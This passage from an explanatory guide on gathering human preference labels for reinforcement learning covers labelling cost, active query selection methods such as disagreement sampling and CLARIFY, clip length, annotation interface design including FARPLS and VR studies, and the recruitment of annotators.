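The total is nine times the viewing time, mostly because three people answer every query. The number of people a task needs depends on the accuracy required. The total excludes platform fees and the researchers' time, which can easily cost more than the labels on a task this small.

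Total training time grows with the number of workers, not the number of queries. If 60 people shared this task instead of six, training would take 30 hours and labelling would still take 17. Yuan and colleagues asked annotators to play each Atari game for at least ten minutes before labelling it. The Atari clips last 2 seconds, so the 2,000 pairs for one game take 67 minutes to view, while seven workers who followed the advice would have played for at least 70 minutes in total. A large crowd finishes sooner, but having each worker do a lot of one task takes less total labour.

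Watching each pair once for all 62,000 Uni-RLHF queries takes 60 hours. With the same assumptions and 100 workers, the whole collection would take about 550 paid hours and cost about $8,300 in wages, ignoring the extra time for the attribute questions. Watching the Playhouse study's long recordings once, about 30,400 hours at normal speed, would cost about $456,000 at the same wage.

### How many queries to plan for

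The number of queries reported in published studies varies widely, partly because many of the answers come from scripted teachers and cost nothing. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for choosing pairs that are easier to tell apart, used 1,000 to 2,000 scripted answers for simulated running and walking but 30,000 for tasks with a robot arm. At 8 seconds each, 30,000 answers would take one person about 67 hours, not counting the time to check them.

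The same paper reports how the average return changed with the number of queries. The scripted teacher in this test answered at random when two clips came from runs with similar returns. The agent trained with S-EPOA reached an average return of 444 with 500 queries, 464 with 1,000 and 507 with 2,000, so four times the labour raised the return by 14%. With 10,000 queries the average was 569, but the spread between runs was 197, so the last gain could be due to chance. With SURF, an older method, the return rose from 404 to 488 over the first 2,000 queries and then fell to 468 at 10,000.

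At the other extreme, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* used only 68 synthetic answers per task. Averaged over 12 tasks, agents trained on the resulting rewards did about as well as those trained on the built-in reward, or slightly worse. This result with synthetic answers does not justify budgeting for only 68 answers from a crowd.

The synthetic answers were all based on a single reward, with 5 to 15% of them wrong, whereas a crowd's answers reflect several people's ideas of good behaviour. The agents also learned offline, where an agent that stays close to good recorded behaviour may do well enough even with a rough reward.

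No formula gives the right number of labels, so it makes sense to buy them in batches. After each batch, the team retrains the reward model and an agent, and it stops buying when neither improves much. A team that plans for 2,000 queries and stops at 1,000 saves nearly half the wages.

### Ways to choose the pairs

A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs, so 2,000 queries cover 0.4% of them. The simplest way to choose which pairs to query is at random. Random sampling needs no reward model, so the software can send out every query on the first day to as many workers as the project has. Yuan and colleagues call it the most common baseline and note that it often competes well with more sophisticated methods.

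In active learning, the software uses what the reward model has learned so far to choose the next queries. The usual method is disagreement sampling. Yuan and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Annotators compare 20 random pairs.
2. The software trains several reward models on these answers. They differ because each starts from different random settings.
3. Each model predicts the chance that the first clip wins, for every candidate pair.
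4. The software calculates the variance of these predictions, and annotators compare the 40 pairs with the highest variance.
5. The software retrains the models on all 60 answers, picks another 40 pairs in the same way, and trains the final reward model on all 100.

Suppose three models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred. The variance is 0.107, and whichever clip the labeller prefers, at least one model's prediction will be badly wrong. If all three models say 50%, the variance is 0 and the software does not select the pair.

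Entropy sampling measures how uncertain the models' average prediction is. That average is 50% in both examples, so both pairs get the maximum entropy of 1 bit. This is a weakness, because when every model predicts 50%, the clips may be equally good.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* mainly uses information gain, which subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which model was right:

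$$G = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here p_m is model m's predicted probability that the first clip is preferred, p̄ is the average of these probabilities over all M models, and H is the entropy in bits. For the predictions of 90%, 50% and 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. If all three models predict 50%, the gain is zero.

Another option is to choose clips of the agent's recent behaviour, which is close to its current policy. Answers about a robot's early stumbling are of little use once it can walk. This option only applies to online collection, where people label clips while the agent is still learning.

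All the active methods make the work harder to organise. Workers have to wait while the software retrains and chooses the next query, unless it sends queries in large batches. In the 2026 study, which chose queries one at a time, 60 queries took about 12 minutes with the study's own method and 13 hours with the slowest alternative. Large batches reduce the waiting but can contain near-duplicates, because one strange clip may score highly when paired with any of dozens of others.

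### A test with 100 labels

Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which pairs of clips crowd workers should label, collecting 100 new comparisons for each. They scored the resulting agents on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, random pairs scored 42.75, entropy sampling 44.53 and disagreement sampling 63.28. The same training algorithm scored 87.1 with the full 2,000 crowd labels. Disagreement sampling closed nearly half the gap between random pairs and the full set with only 100 comparisons, although each score averages only three runs.

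The second task, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze (antmaze), seems to support this, but two of its results also appear in the paper's main tables under other settings. Random pairs scored 46.95 ± 11.91, entropy 62.69 ± 7.51 and disagreement 64.43 ± 6.57. The main tables give the random result for a different training algorithm, and the entropy result for the same algorithm trained on the main crowd dataset, which has 2,000 queries for this maze. Two averages and their spreads are very unlikely to match to the second decimal by chance. A copying mistake is the most likely explanation, and without a correction the maze results can't support either method.

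The evidence from this test is therefore limited to one robot and three runs per method. The result on Hopper is encouraging, but entropy sampling barely beat random choice there, so even for Hopper it would be too broad to conclude that active learning helps.

### Informative pairs can be hard to answer

The pairs that would teach a reward model the most are often pairs that people can't tell apart. Mu and colleagues showed this for disagreement sampling. They assume that each reward model estimates a clip's return with a random error of typical size c, and that the true returns differ by Δ. The variance of the predicted preferences is then approximately

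$$V \approx \mu(1-\mu)\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right), \quad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \quad t = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

With c = 1, the variance is 0.063 when the returns are equal, 0.022 when they differ by 3, and 0.006 when they differ by 5. The software picks the pairs with the highest variance, so it tends to pick clips with nearly equal returns.

This result rests on the strong assumption that c is the same for every clip. Disagreement sampling is meant to find behaviour that the models haven't yet learned to score, where their errors should be larger. If c is 3 for an unfamiliar pair whose returns differ by 3, the variance is 0.124, twice that of a familiar pair with equal returns. So the software may well pick pairs of clearly different clips early on. Close pairs become more of a problem as the models learn and their errors become more similar across clips.

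To test whether close pairs cause mistakes, Mu and colleagues themselves labeled 60 queries at each of several differences in return, using 1.5-second clips. As the difference shrank, their answers matched the built-in reward less often. They knew the tasks and had written instructions that roughly followed the built-in reward, so most mismatches were probably mistakes of perception. Crowd workers would presumably find such pairs at least as hard.

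S-EPOA tries to avoid them. Before any labelling, the agent learns a range of distinct behaviours, called skills, without a reward. The software then estimates the return of each skill and scores a candidate pair by

$$I = (1 + D)(1 + V)$$

D is the difference in estimated return between the two skills and V is the disagreement between the reward models, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A pair with D = 0.1 and V = 1 scores 2.2, while a pair with D = 0.8 and V = 0.5 scores 2.7. S-EPOA would choose the second pair even though its disagreement is lower.

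Mu and colleagues measured the effect with a scripted teacher that could tell two clips apart only if the returns of the full runs they came from differed by at least 30% of the recent average. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the teacher could distinguish 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement and 46% of those chosen by S-EPOA. It answered the rest at random, so about 38% of all its answers were wrong with disagreement and 27% with S-EPOA. The improvement was much smaller for a four-legged robot, from 36% to 38% for walking and from 25% to 29% for running.

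The labellers, who were again the authors, also found S-EPOA's pairs easier to distinguish than those of three other methods. But this test had only 20 labels per run and three runs per method.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, adapted the idea to offline collection, where the software can't get more varied behaviour from the agent. Annotators may skip a pair they can't judge. The software trains a network to place each clip at a point in an abstract space, moving the two clips in a pair apart if an annotator gave a clear answer and together if the annotator skipped. A second training term keeps preferred clips near other preferred clips, and rejected clips near other rejected ones.

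The distance between two clips then predicts whether people can tell them apart. If annotators gave clear answers to 80% of past pairs at one distance and 60% at another, the selection rule gives new pairs at the first distance nearly three times the weight of those at the second. From the pairs that pass this filter, the software picks those with the most disagreement.

When a scripted teacher skipped close pairs, CLARIFY had the best average result of six methods on all nine simulated tasks at the lower level of skipping and on eight at the higher level. Some tasks remained very hard. For example, at the lower level, the robot arm closed a box in 29% of attempts, compared with 95% when it trained on the built-in reward. Mu and colleagues also report that CLARIFY's queries were easier to distinguish in experiments with people.

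However, a project shouldn't remove every close pair. If annotators only compare good walks with falls, their answers provide little information for training the reward model to distinguish a good walk from an excellent one. Close pairs can also be useful if annotators have an "equal" button, because the model can be trained to give tied clips similar returns. S-EPOA required every answer to favour one clip, so a real tie would produce an arbitrary label. A separate "can't tell" button also helps, because equally good clips and confusing clips need different treatment.

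### Active learning on crowd labels

On synthetic labels, the 2026 study found that the benefit of choosing queries depended heavily on how the reward model learned. It compared active and random versions of five learning methods, measuring how well and how quickly each learned to predict unseen answers. Choosing queries by information gain rather than at random improved the usual group of separately trained models by 0.12 on the study's scale. It improved the study's own method by only 0.01, which could be chance (p = 0.077), and didn't improve a method called dropout at all.

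The study's own method was still 0.05 ahead of the group of models when both chose their queries actively. By subtraction, its lead with random queries would have been about 0.04. A better way of learning from the answers can therefore help more than a better way of choosing the questions. The selection rule also mattered, since neither of the two strongest methods beat its own random version when it used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain.

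None of the five methods predicted the Uni-RLHF crowd labels well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* explains this by differing preferences among annotators, which is plausible, especially as its own method assumes a single annotator. But mistakes and clips that annotators couldn't tell apart could produce the same result, and separating the causes would require several answers to the same queries.

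Differing preferences would cause particular trouble for entropy sampling. If half the crowd prefers fast walking and half prefers steady walking, the predicted chance that a fast clip is chosen over a steady one stays near 50% however many answers come in. The software keeps treating the pair as uncertain, so it keeps selecting similar pairs for paid comparison.

For a crowd, random pairs are therefore the safer starting point. A team that wants to try active learning can collect 100 random and 100 chosen queries from the same workers, then compare reward models trained on each set. With three annotators per query and 8 seconds per answer, this takes about 1.3 hours of labelling. The team needs to test both models on the same random pairs, because chosen pairs would not represent the behaviour the reward model has to score.

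### How long the clips should be

Longer clips take more time to label, but less than proportionally. If deciding takes 4 seconds regardless of length, halving a clip from 4 seconds to 2 reduces the time per query by only 25%, from 8 seconds to 6. The saving disappears if annotators replay the shorter clips.

A short clip may also hide the difference that matters. If one robot walks at 1 metre a second and another at 1.1, they are 15 cm apart after 1.5 seconds and 40 cm apart after 4. Annotators also need to see the whole of an event, such as a fall or a lane change, and what led up to it.

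Long clips make it harder to learn which steps caused the answer, so the 2026 study used short segments for most of its experiments. It used full attempts for robot datasets that record only whether each whole attempt succeeded, where this difficulty is unavoidable.

Yuan and colleagues varied clip length by domain. Walking and maze clips had 200 steps and lasted 4 seconds, simulated hand and driving clips had 50 steps and lasted 3.3 seconds, and Atari clips had 40 steps and lasted 2 seconds. The driving simulator advances a tenth of a second per step, so 50 steps cover 5 seconds of driving. If each step is one video frame, the driving clips play at one and a half times real speed, which saves time but makes the cars look faster than they are.

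Software can also get more training data from a pair of clips after someone has compared them. In the *S-EPOA* experiments, Mu and colleagues used a technique from SURF that cuts a shorter piece out of each clip and gives the new pair the original answer. With SURF's settings, a 60-step clip yields pieces of 45 to 55 steps. This usually does no harm, but if the robot fell in the last five steps, a pair that leaves out the fall still gets the answer the fall caused.

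A reasonable clip length is the shortest that shows a complete event people can judge, such as a few strides, a lane change or a grasp. A pilot study can test two lengths on the same recordings and compare accuracy per paid minute.

### Labels from models

The reward model can supply some labels. Another part of the SURF technique runs the model on unlabelled pairs and uses its predictions as labels when its confidence is high enough. SURF set the threshold at 99.9%, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a predicted difference in return of at least 6.9. When Mu and colleagues removed the data augmentation, both S-EPOA and an older method did worse on a four-legged running task with a scripted teacher. The reward model's labels need no human labour, but they can't correct its errors about what people want, because they come from the same model.

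In simulation, a program can make the comparisons that depend on recorded facts. Yuan and colleagues' instructions for judging driving begin with whether a car reached its endpoint, left the road or collided. The simulator records all of this, so people only need to judge the pairs that these facts leave undecided. The program could also make judgments that are nearly impossible by eye, such as whether two average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres a second.

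A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can compare frames from two clips against a written description of the task. Its labels cost little and need no simulator data, but it can miss events between frames. Eight frames from a 4-second clip are half a second apart, which is long enough for a robot to stumble and recover. The model's mistakes may also be systematic. If it rates robots with an upright torso higher even when they drag a leg, 10,000 more labels will repeat the error, whereas independent mistakes by different people tend to cancel out.

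Before relying on such labels, a team should have people answer a random sample of the same queries. If the model agrees with people on 80% of 200 queries, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The team should compare this rate with how often two people agree with each other, preferably counting close and clearly different pairs separately, because high overall agreement may only mean that most of the sample was easy. Asking the model each question twice, with the clips swapped, reveals answers that depend on the order.

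If the model passes and takes over 60% of the labelling for the walking task in the table, human labelling falls from 17.3 hours to 6.9. Checking the model on 200 queries with three annotators adds about 1.3 hours, and training the workers still takes 3. The total falls from 20.3 hours to 11.2, a saving of 45%. The saving will probably be somewhat smaller in practice, because the pairs left for people will be the ones that take longest to judge.

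## Designing the annotation interface

The interface affects both how fast annotators work and what they answer. If finding the right button takes one extra second per answer, collecting three answers to each of the 62,000 Uni-RLHF queries takes about 52 hours longer. Other design mistakes don't slow annotators down but change the labels. Without an "equal" button, for example, nobody can tell afterwards which answers were guesses.

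### The standard screen

The usual screen shows a short description of the task, two clips side by side and a few answer buttons. Christiano and colleagues used this layout in 2017, and *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) built on it for videos of a robot arm. In the *FARPLS* version, a button between the clips plays both at once, and each clip also has its own controls.

Playing two clips side by side is faster than playing them in turn and makes a difference in speed obvious. But people can only follow one robot closely at a time, so an annotator watching the left clip may miss a half-second stumble in the right one. Playing the clips in turn lets the annotator give each one full attention, but they have to remember the first while watching the second.

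De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) played clips one after the other in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, a study of a wheeled robot driving past a person. A two-second label, "A" or "B", came before each clip, and the answer buttons stayed off until both clips had finished. With 4-second clips, annotators would wait 12 seconds before they could answer, compared with 4 seconds if both clips played at once.

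The study also allowed no replays, so everyone saw each pair once per view, but a participant who looked away had to guess. Crowd workers will look away fairly often, so it makes sense to allow replays and record how many times each annotator uses them. If many people replay a pair, it is probably hard to judge or its clips are too short.

The software should also randomize which clip appears on the left. Suppose annotators can't decide on 20% of pairs and always press "left" for those. If the agent's newer behaviour is always on the right, its older behaviour wins all the undecided pairs, and the reward model learns to favour the older behaviour. With random sides, the same habit only adds random errors. It also becomes easy to detect, because without it the share of "left" in 1,000 left-or-right answers should normally fall between 47% and 53%. The software also has to save which clip was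 on which side. If it swaps the clips on the screen but doesn't swap the answers back, about half the labels will be reversed and the data will be useless.

Keyboard shortcuts save a mouse movement on every query. In *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers pressed the left or right arrow to choose a clip and the space bar for a tie. However, a double press can answer the next query before its clips have played. An interface that ignores the keys until the clips end and provides an undo key should prevent most of these mistakes. Some kinds of feedback need other controls. The freeform preferences of Torne and colleagues need a text box, and in the GUIDE system people rate a running agent by hovering the mouse over a scale.

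### What the answer buttons do to the data

| Button | Stored label | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | Raises the left clip's predicted return relative to the right clip's |
| Right | (0, 1) | Does the opposite |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | Draws the two predicted returns together |
| Can't tell | None | No effect, because training leaves the pair out |

Annotators can easily confuse the "equal" and "can't tell" buttons. Suppose the reward model correctly scores clip A 3 points above clip B, but an annotator finds the clips confusing and presses "equal". Training then pulls the two returns together about half as hard as if the annotator had picked the wrong clip. Pressing "can't tell" would have done no harm. The wording therefore matters, and "both equally good or bad" is clearer than "equal".

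Some projects avoid ties. De Heuvel and colleagues offered only A or B, and *Residual Reward Models* asked its volunteers to mark ties as rarely as possible. Every query then produces a label that looks clear, but if a fifth of the pairs really are tied, a fifth of the labels are random, and the reward model treats them like any other answer. However, an "equal" button lets a tired worker rush through a hundred queries by pressing it each time. Keeping the button and monitoring how often each worker uses it seems better than removing it.

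A separate button for technical problems is also useful. CLARIFY learns from skipped pairs which clips people can't distinguish, so it would draw the wrong conclusion about a pair that workers skipped because its video didn't load.

### Helping annotators notice more

Lyu and colleagues first studied what people struggle with on the standard screen. They asked 12 people, most of whom knew little about robotics, to compare 36 pairs of clips in which a simulated arm moves a can from a table into a bin. Participants averaged about 26 seconds per pair. They then watched recordings of their own screens and explained their choices.

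Many participants had trouble deciding what mattered. One first treated knocking the can over as a serious failure because he thought the robot wouldn't be able to grab it afterwards. He changed his priorities after seeing a robot push a can over and then pick it up, so his earlier answers presumably followed a different rule from his later ones. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long because they didn't know how long the paths usually were.

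Participants also overlooked details. One missed a small collision between the can and the table, and nobody could see contact forces or power use in a video. Boredom was the other problem. One person called the work "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

The researchers designed FARPLS, a web-based labelling system, around these problems. It calculates 11 features of each recording from the simulator's data:

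- **Safety:** collisions, distances (such as how close the can comes to the table's edge) and contact force.
- **Efficiency:** speed, path length, time and power use.
- **Quality of movement:** smoothness of speed, smoothness of the path, the angle between gripper and can, and where the gripper holds the can.

Buttons let annotators jump to moments such as a collision, the pick-up or the release. Clicking one repeats that moment, in both clips if they share it, so it's easy to compare how high each robot lifted the can. FARPLS also picks out the most unusual feature of each recording and draws a chart of its values across the whole dataset. It measures how unusual a value x is by

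$$z = \frac{|x - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average across the dataset and σ is the standard deviation. If the can's path averages 90 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a path of 120 cm has a z of 3, and FARPLS would show it ahead of a speed with a z of 1. The chart also marks the other clip's value, which helps people who don't know what counts as long.

FARPLS shows annotators varied behaviour first and leaves more similar pairs for later, to help them settle on criteria early. It repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 pairs and then after every ten. The annotator sees a message of praise if the two answers match, or a suggestion to take a break if they don't.

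The researchers tested FARPLS with 42 new participants, half of whom used a plain screen with a progress bar. Everyone compared 105 different pairs and saw ten of them again. People using FARPLS repeated their earlier answer 89% of the time, against 79% for the plain screen. But they took 39% longer, averaging 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350, or about 16 seconds per answer instead of 12. They found the work less boring and reported about the same mental effort (3.0 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale).

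The plain-screen group was fairly confident in its answers, even though 18 of its 21 members overlooked power use and 14 overlooked contact force. Asking annotators how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for checking their work.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra time FARPLS takes roughly cancels out its gain in consistency. If people have a fixed preference for every pair and sometimes pick the other clip by accident, 79% consistency means that about 12% of answers are slips, and 89% means about 6%. At the measured speeds, an annotator then gives at most 2.4 bits of information a minute on the plain screen and 2.5 with FARPLS. On these assumptions, FARPLS is most useful when clips are scarce, as with a real robot, because each pair yields a more reliable answer. If a simulator can produce endless clips, collecting more answers on a plain screen works about as well.

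The test can't show which part of FARPLS helped, because the charts, the moment buttons, the order of the pairs and the messages all changed together. The messages alone may have been enough, since someone who has just read "Feeling tired?" will probably watch more carefully. All the pairs also came from only 30 recordings, so each participant saw each recording about seven times and could get to know it. Participants would presumably find it harder to be consistent if nearly every clip were new.

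Consistent answers can still be poor ones. FARPLS highlights unusual features, which may not be the important ones. If annotators always prefer the shorter path because the chart draws attention to it, they will be consistent, but the reward model will overvalue short paths. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so nobody knows whether the FARPLS labels produce a better agent. Someone also has to define and program the features for each new task, and a real robot may not have the sensors to measure them.

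### Comparing groups of clips

If an annotator can see that eight clips show falls and another eight show steady walking, comparing them two at a time wastes effort. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tried letting people compare whole groups with a tool called CLRVis. As Kompatscher and colleagues describe it, annotators explored a map on which similar behaviours were meant to lie close together, selected two clusters and ranked one above the other. The clusters contained single images rather than clips. The software turned each ranking into a comparison for every pair of images across the two clusters, so ranking eight images over eight others gave 64 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the tool with real users.

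Kompatscher and colleagues developed the idea for video in 2025. The left half of their screen shows all the clips in a round chart. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and the outer rings join similar clips into larger and larger groups. An annotator can click a small group of nearly identical falls or a large group of falls of all kinds. Grey lines across the middle mark suggested comparisons, and coloured lines mark completed ones. The right half plays the two selected groups, and the annotator can remove a clip or move it to the other group before choosing the better group.

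To find similar clips, the software compares the robots' recorded movements after stretching or compressing them in time, so two robots that make the same movement at different speeds still count as similar. It suggests groups by the score

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r \cdot v_{\text{within}}}$$

v_between is how much three reward models disagree, on average, about pairs with one clip from each group. v_within is the same for pairs inside a group, and r is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to the denominator so that it can't be zero.) With v_between = 0.08 and v_within = 0.02, two groups of eight score 4, while a group of eight and a group of four score only 2.

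Comparing a group of eight clips with a group of five could produce 40 pairs, but the software creates only eight, enough to use every clip at least once. When the researchers tried using all the pairs, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. These pairs can also be wrong even if the annotator judges the groups correctly as a whole, because the worst clip in the better group may be worse than the best clip in the other.

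Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tested the tool. After half an hour of training, each spent 21 minutes giving feedback with the group tool and 21 with an ordinary two-clip screen, in varying order. The task was to make Hopper, the one-legged robot, move to the right, with the height of its centre as a tiebreaker.

The experts produced 86.7% more labelled pairs with the group tool in the same time, so each pair took a little over half as long. According to the built-in reward, 10.8% of the pairs made with the tool were wrong, compared with 12.8% without it. However, the total includes pairs that the software derived from the experts' decisions, which are not separate human judgments. Eight pairs derived from one wrong decision share the same mistake, so they are worth less than eight pairs judged one by one.

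The agents reached an average return of 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with the two-clip screen. The group tool produced the better agent in seven of ten cases, but with so few participants the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group tool more useful but also more demanding. Even the person who used it to train the best agent of all said the two-clip screen took less mental effort.

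The paper's headline figure, a 69.34% improvement in the agents' returns, comes from tests in which a program simulated the annotator. The tests covered six tasks, with five runs per method and 400 comparisons per run. The program made each comparison using the built-in reward with some noise. When simulating a person exploring the chart, it also used the real returns to choose which groups to compare. A human would have to judge the returns by eye, so the simulated explorer had an unfair advantage.

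The figure probably isn't a percentage increase in return either. The paper reports a gain of 41.3% from groups without exploration and a further 28.04% from exploration, which add up to exactly 69.34%. This suggests the gains are differences on a rescaled score, since successive percentage increases would compound. The actual returns rose by 68% for Hopper but only about 1% in a simple grid world.

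Most of the simulated gain may come from having more labels. The exploring program produced an average of 690 pairs, compared with 400 for ordinary comparison. When the researchers gave every method the same number of pairs, exploration still did better, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.078). Groups without exploration did significantly worse than ordinary comparison.

The group tool is risky for a crowd. If workers need half an hour longer to learn it than the standard screen, and then speed up as much as the experts did, it saves them time only on jobs that would take more than about 65 minutes with ordinary comparisons. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and well-trained users. A careless worker could also do much more damage, since one wrong click on groups of eight creates eight wrong labels. The tool looks better suited to a few experts who want to teach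 an agent something specific. The researchers themselves used it to teach Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 derived pairs in 34 minutes.

### Virtual reality and flat screens

Even with the same clips and buttons, the point of view can affect what people prefer. De Heuvel and colleagues asked 31 participants to compare 25 pairs of routes that a robot could take around boxes and past a standing person. Each participant judged every pair in three ways: in a virtual-reality headset, in a flat video from the standing person's viewpoint, and in a flat video from above. The order of the views and pairs was random. This gave 2,325 answers.

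| Views compared | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Headset and view from above | 69.2% |
| Headset and first-person video | 68.6% |
| View from above and first-person video | 67.0% |

Random answers would agree 50% of the time, so participants changed their answers on many pairs. But the study didn't repeat any pairs within the same view, so we don't know how often people would have changed their answers anyway and can't attribute the difference to the view. If every participant had a fixed preference but answered against it by mistake 19% of the time, agreement would be about 69% even if the view had no effect. That much inconsistency is plausible, because people using the plain screen in the FARPLS study contradicted themselves on 21% of repeated pairs, although their task was different.

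The display seems to have affected participants' choices. When their answers differed between the headset and a flat screen, they tended to choose shorter, more direct routes on the flat screen, some of which passed closer to the person. In the headset they accepted more curved routes that left more room. Random mistakes wouldn't favour one kind of route, and the pattern makes sense because a robot rolling towards you feels closer in a headset than in a small video. But de Heuvel and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance, because they hadn't controlled how the routes in each pair differed.

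They also trained a navigation policy on the answers from each view. The headset policy kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 m from the person, the first-person policy 1.28 m and the overhead policy 1.20 m, compared with 1.25 m for a policy trained without preferences. This order fits the explanation, but two policies trained on identical data can differ by a few centimetres. The researchers report only one policy per view, so it's hard to say how much of the differences comes from the labels.

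Participants felt more confident with the headset, and about 81% ranked it most useful. This doesn't show that their answers were better, and few crowd workers own a headset. A more practical lesson is to keep the same view throughout data collection. A team that has to change the camera halfway should show some pairs twice in the old view, some twice in the new view and some once in each. In this study, repeating five pairs in each view would have added only 20% to the work and given 155 repeats per view for comparison.

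### Showing the built-in score

An interface can show each clip's return under the built-in reward to annotators who can't decide. *Residual Reward Models* did this with clips of a robot arm that had to open a window. The researchers discouraged ties, so volunteers could use the return to choose between clips that looked equally good.

The researchers argue that the volunteers weren't just reading off the score, because they preferred some lower-scoring clips. Those preferences show that the volunteers sometimes ignored the score, but not how often they followed it. The study can't measure how much the score influenced the answers because it had no group that labelled clips without seeing it.

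Showing annotators the score reveals the information their labels are supposed to provide. Suppose annotators judge 70% of pairs easily and agree with the built-in reward on 95% of those, but have to guess on the other 30%. Their overall agreement would be 81.5%, or 96.5% if they followed the score whenever they were unsure. The labels would look excellent, and an agent trained on them would probably do well, but partly because of the built-in reward. In a real project with no built-in reward to show, the method would do worse than the experiment suggested.

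The effect would be largest with active learning, which tends to select close pairs. It may also occur with easy pairs, since people who see "41.2" and "38.7" before watching may look for reasons to prefer the first clip.

Kompatscher and colleagues hid the reward model's predictions from their users to avoid influencing them. Showing predictions could be even worse than showing the built-in score, because annotators might confirm the model's mistakes and the next round of training would then reinforce those mistakes. The charts in FARPLS pose a similar but smaller risk. They show single facts, such as path length, and let the annotator decide whether those facts matter.

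The simplest solution is to hide the score and let people answer "equal" or "can't tell". If the project needs a decision on every pair, a program can break the ties afterwards and mark those labels as synthetic. To measure how much a displayed score influences people's choices, a team can show it on a random half of the queries and compare how often people choose the higher-scoring clip in each half.

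### Software for many annotators and environments

A single researcher can label clips with a small program on a laptop. With a hundred workers and dozens of tasks, the software has to prepare videos, hand out queries and store answers without mixing anything up. Yuan and colleagues divide the Uni-RLHF platform into four parts:

1. A connection to the simulators and recorded datasets supplies the behaviour.
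2. A query sampler chooses which segments to show.
3. A web interface plays them and collects the answers.
4. A translator turns each type of feedback into a standard format for training.

This division makes it easier to add a new environment, because the buttons and training code can stay the same. RLHF-Blender, a 2023 tool, has a similar design but focuses on research into feedback itself. Kompatscher and colleagues say it lets people give several types of feedback, and count it among the modular tools for building interfaces quickly and analysing the results.

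Rendering the videos in advance is usually best. If a hundred workers each take 8 seconds per answer, they need 12 or 13 new pairs every second, which is a lot for a simulator to render on demand but easy for a web server to send as finished files. At half a megabyte per clip, the 124,000 clips in the Uni-RLHF queries would take about 62 gigabytes. Each worker would need a connection of about 1 megabit per second, and the browser should load the next pair while the current one is playing. Otherwise workers wait between queries, and the project either pays them for that time or loses their goodwill.

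Keeping the simulator data behind each video is also useful, because the video alone can't be turned into another view. De Heuvel and colleagues stored the positions of the obstacles and the person, the robot's route, and its observations and actions with each pair of videos, so someone can replay the same scene in a headset or from a new camera angle.

The queue assigns pairs to annotators. If the project needs three answers per pair, the software has to count both the answers it has received and those still in progress, or several annotators may start on the last missing answer at once. It also needs a time limit, so that a pair goes back into the queue when someone closes the browser. Once an annotator has seen all the main kinds of behaviour, FARPLS gives priority to the pairs with the fewest answers, which keeps the number of answers per pair even. The queue must also avoid showing an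 annotator the same pair again by accident, while allowing deliberate repeats.

Queues are harder to manage when the agent is still learning. In the study by Kompatscher and colleagues, the computer spent about two minutes retraining after every three minutes of feedback. Crowd workers who had to wait like that would be idle for about two-fifths of their paid time. Giving them queries from another task while they wait avoids this, but they have to switch between sets of instructions.

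A shared database should store each annotator's answer to each query as a separate entry. Each entry should record the two clips, which side each appeared on, the answer, the time it took, the number of replays, and the versions of the screen and instructions. Saving only the majority answer takes less space, but makes it impossible to check later whether one worker always pressed "left" or whether ties doubled on the day someone changed the wording of a button.

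## Recruiting, instructing and training annotators

Even with a clear interface, people can answer every query without understanding the task. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 60 people recruited online learned a simple delivery game and then compared clips of it. The researchers discarded the answers of 33 of them, who had scored poorly on a comprehension test or shown signs of inattention.

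### Who does the labelling

A project can get labels from its own authors, their colleagues, students, an open crowd platform or a team it manages. The table gives the typical case for each source.

| Pool | Cost | Skill | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Salaries, but no training | Know the task and the agent's usual mistakes | Themselves |
| Colleagues | Salaries or favours | Understand reinforcement learning, need a short briefing | A small technical group |
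| Students | Small payments | Learn quickly, vary in motivation | Young, educated people from one place |
| Open crowd platform | Wages, fees and many discarded answers | Unknown until tested | A wider public, within the platform's membership |
| Managed team | Wages and supervision | Grows with practice | Whoever the manager hires |

For one small task, using an author as the annotator may be the cheapest choice. If an author's time costs $60 an hour, answering 2,000 queries once takes 4.4 hours and costs $267. Crowd workers would cost an estimated $304, but that buys three answers per query. Answering all 62,000 Uni-RLHF queries would take the same author 138 hours, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work. A crowd is mainly useful because it finishes sooner, and it also provides second opinions.

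Authors also know what result they hope for. They may recognise clips from their own method and judge them favourably, so the software should hide each clip's source. Colleagues have less at stake and can handle difficult tools, such as the group-comparison screen that Kompatscher et al. tested with experts. Students are easy to reach but may find it hard to refuse their own lecturer, so someone else should ask them.

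An open platform can supply many people quickly, but they also leave quickly, and the project can rarely ask them to explain an odd answer. In a managed team, the same people can work on several tasks, and a supervisor can correct a misunderstanding before it affects thousands of labels. The Uni-RLHF campaign was closer to a managed team. Yuan and colleagues recruited workers from many professions, checked labels during the work, and rewrote the task descriptions when they saw common problems.

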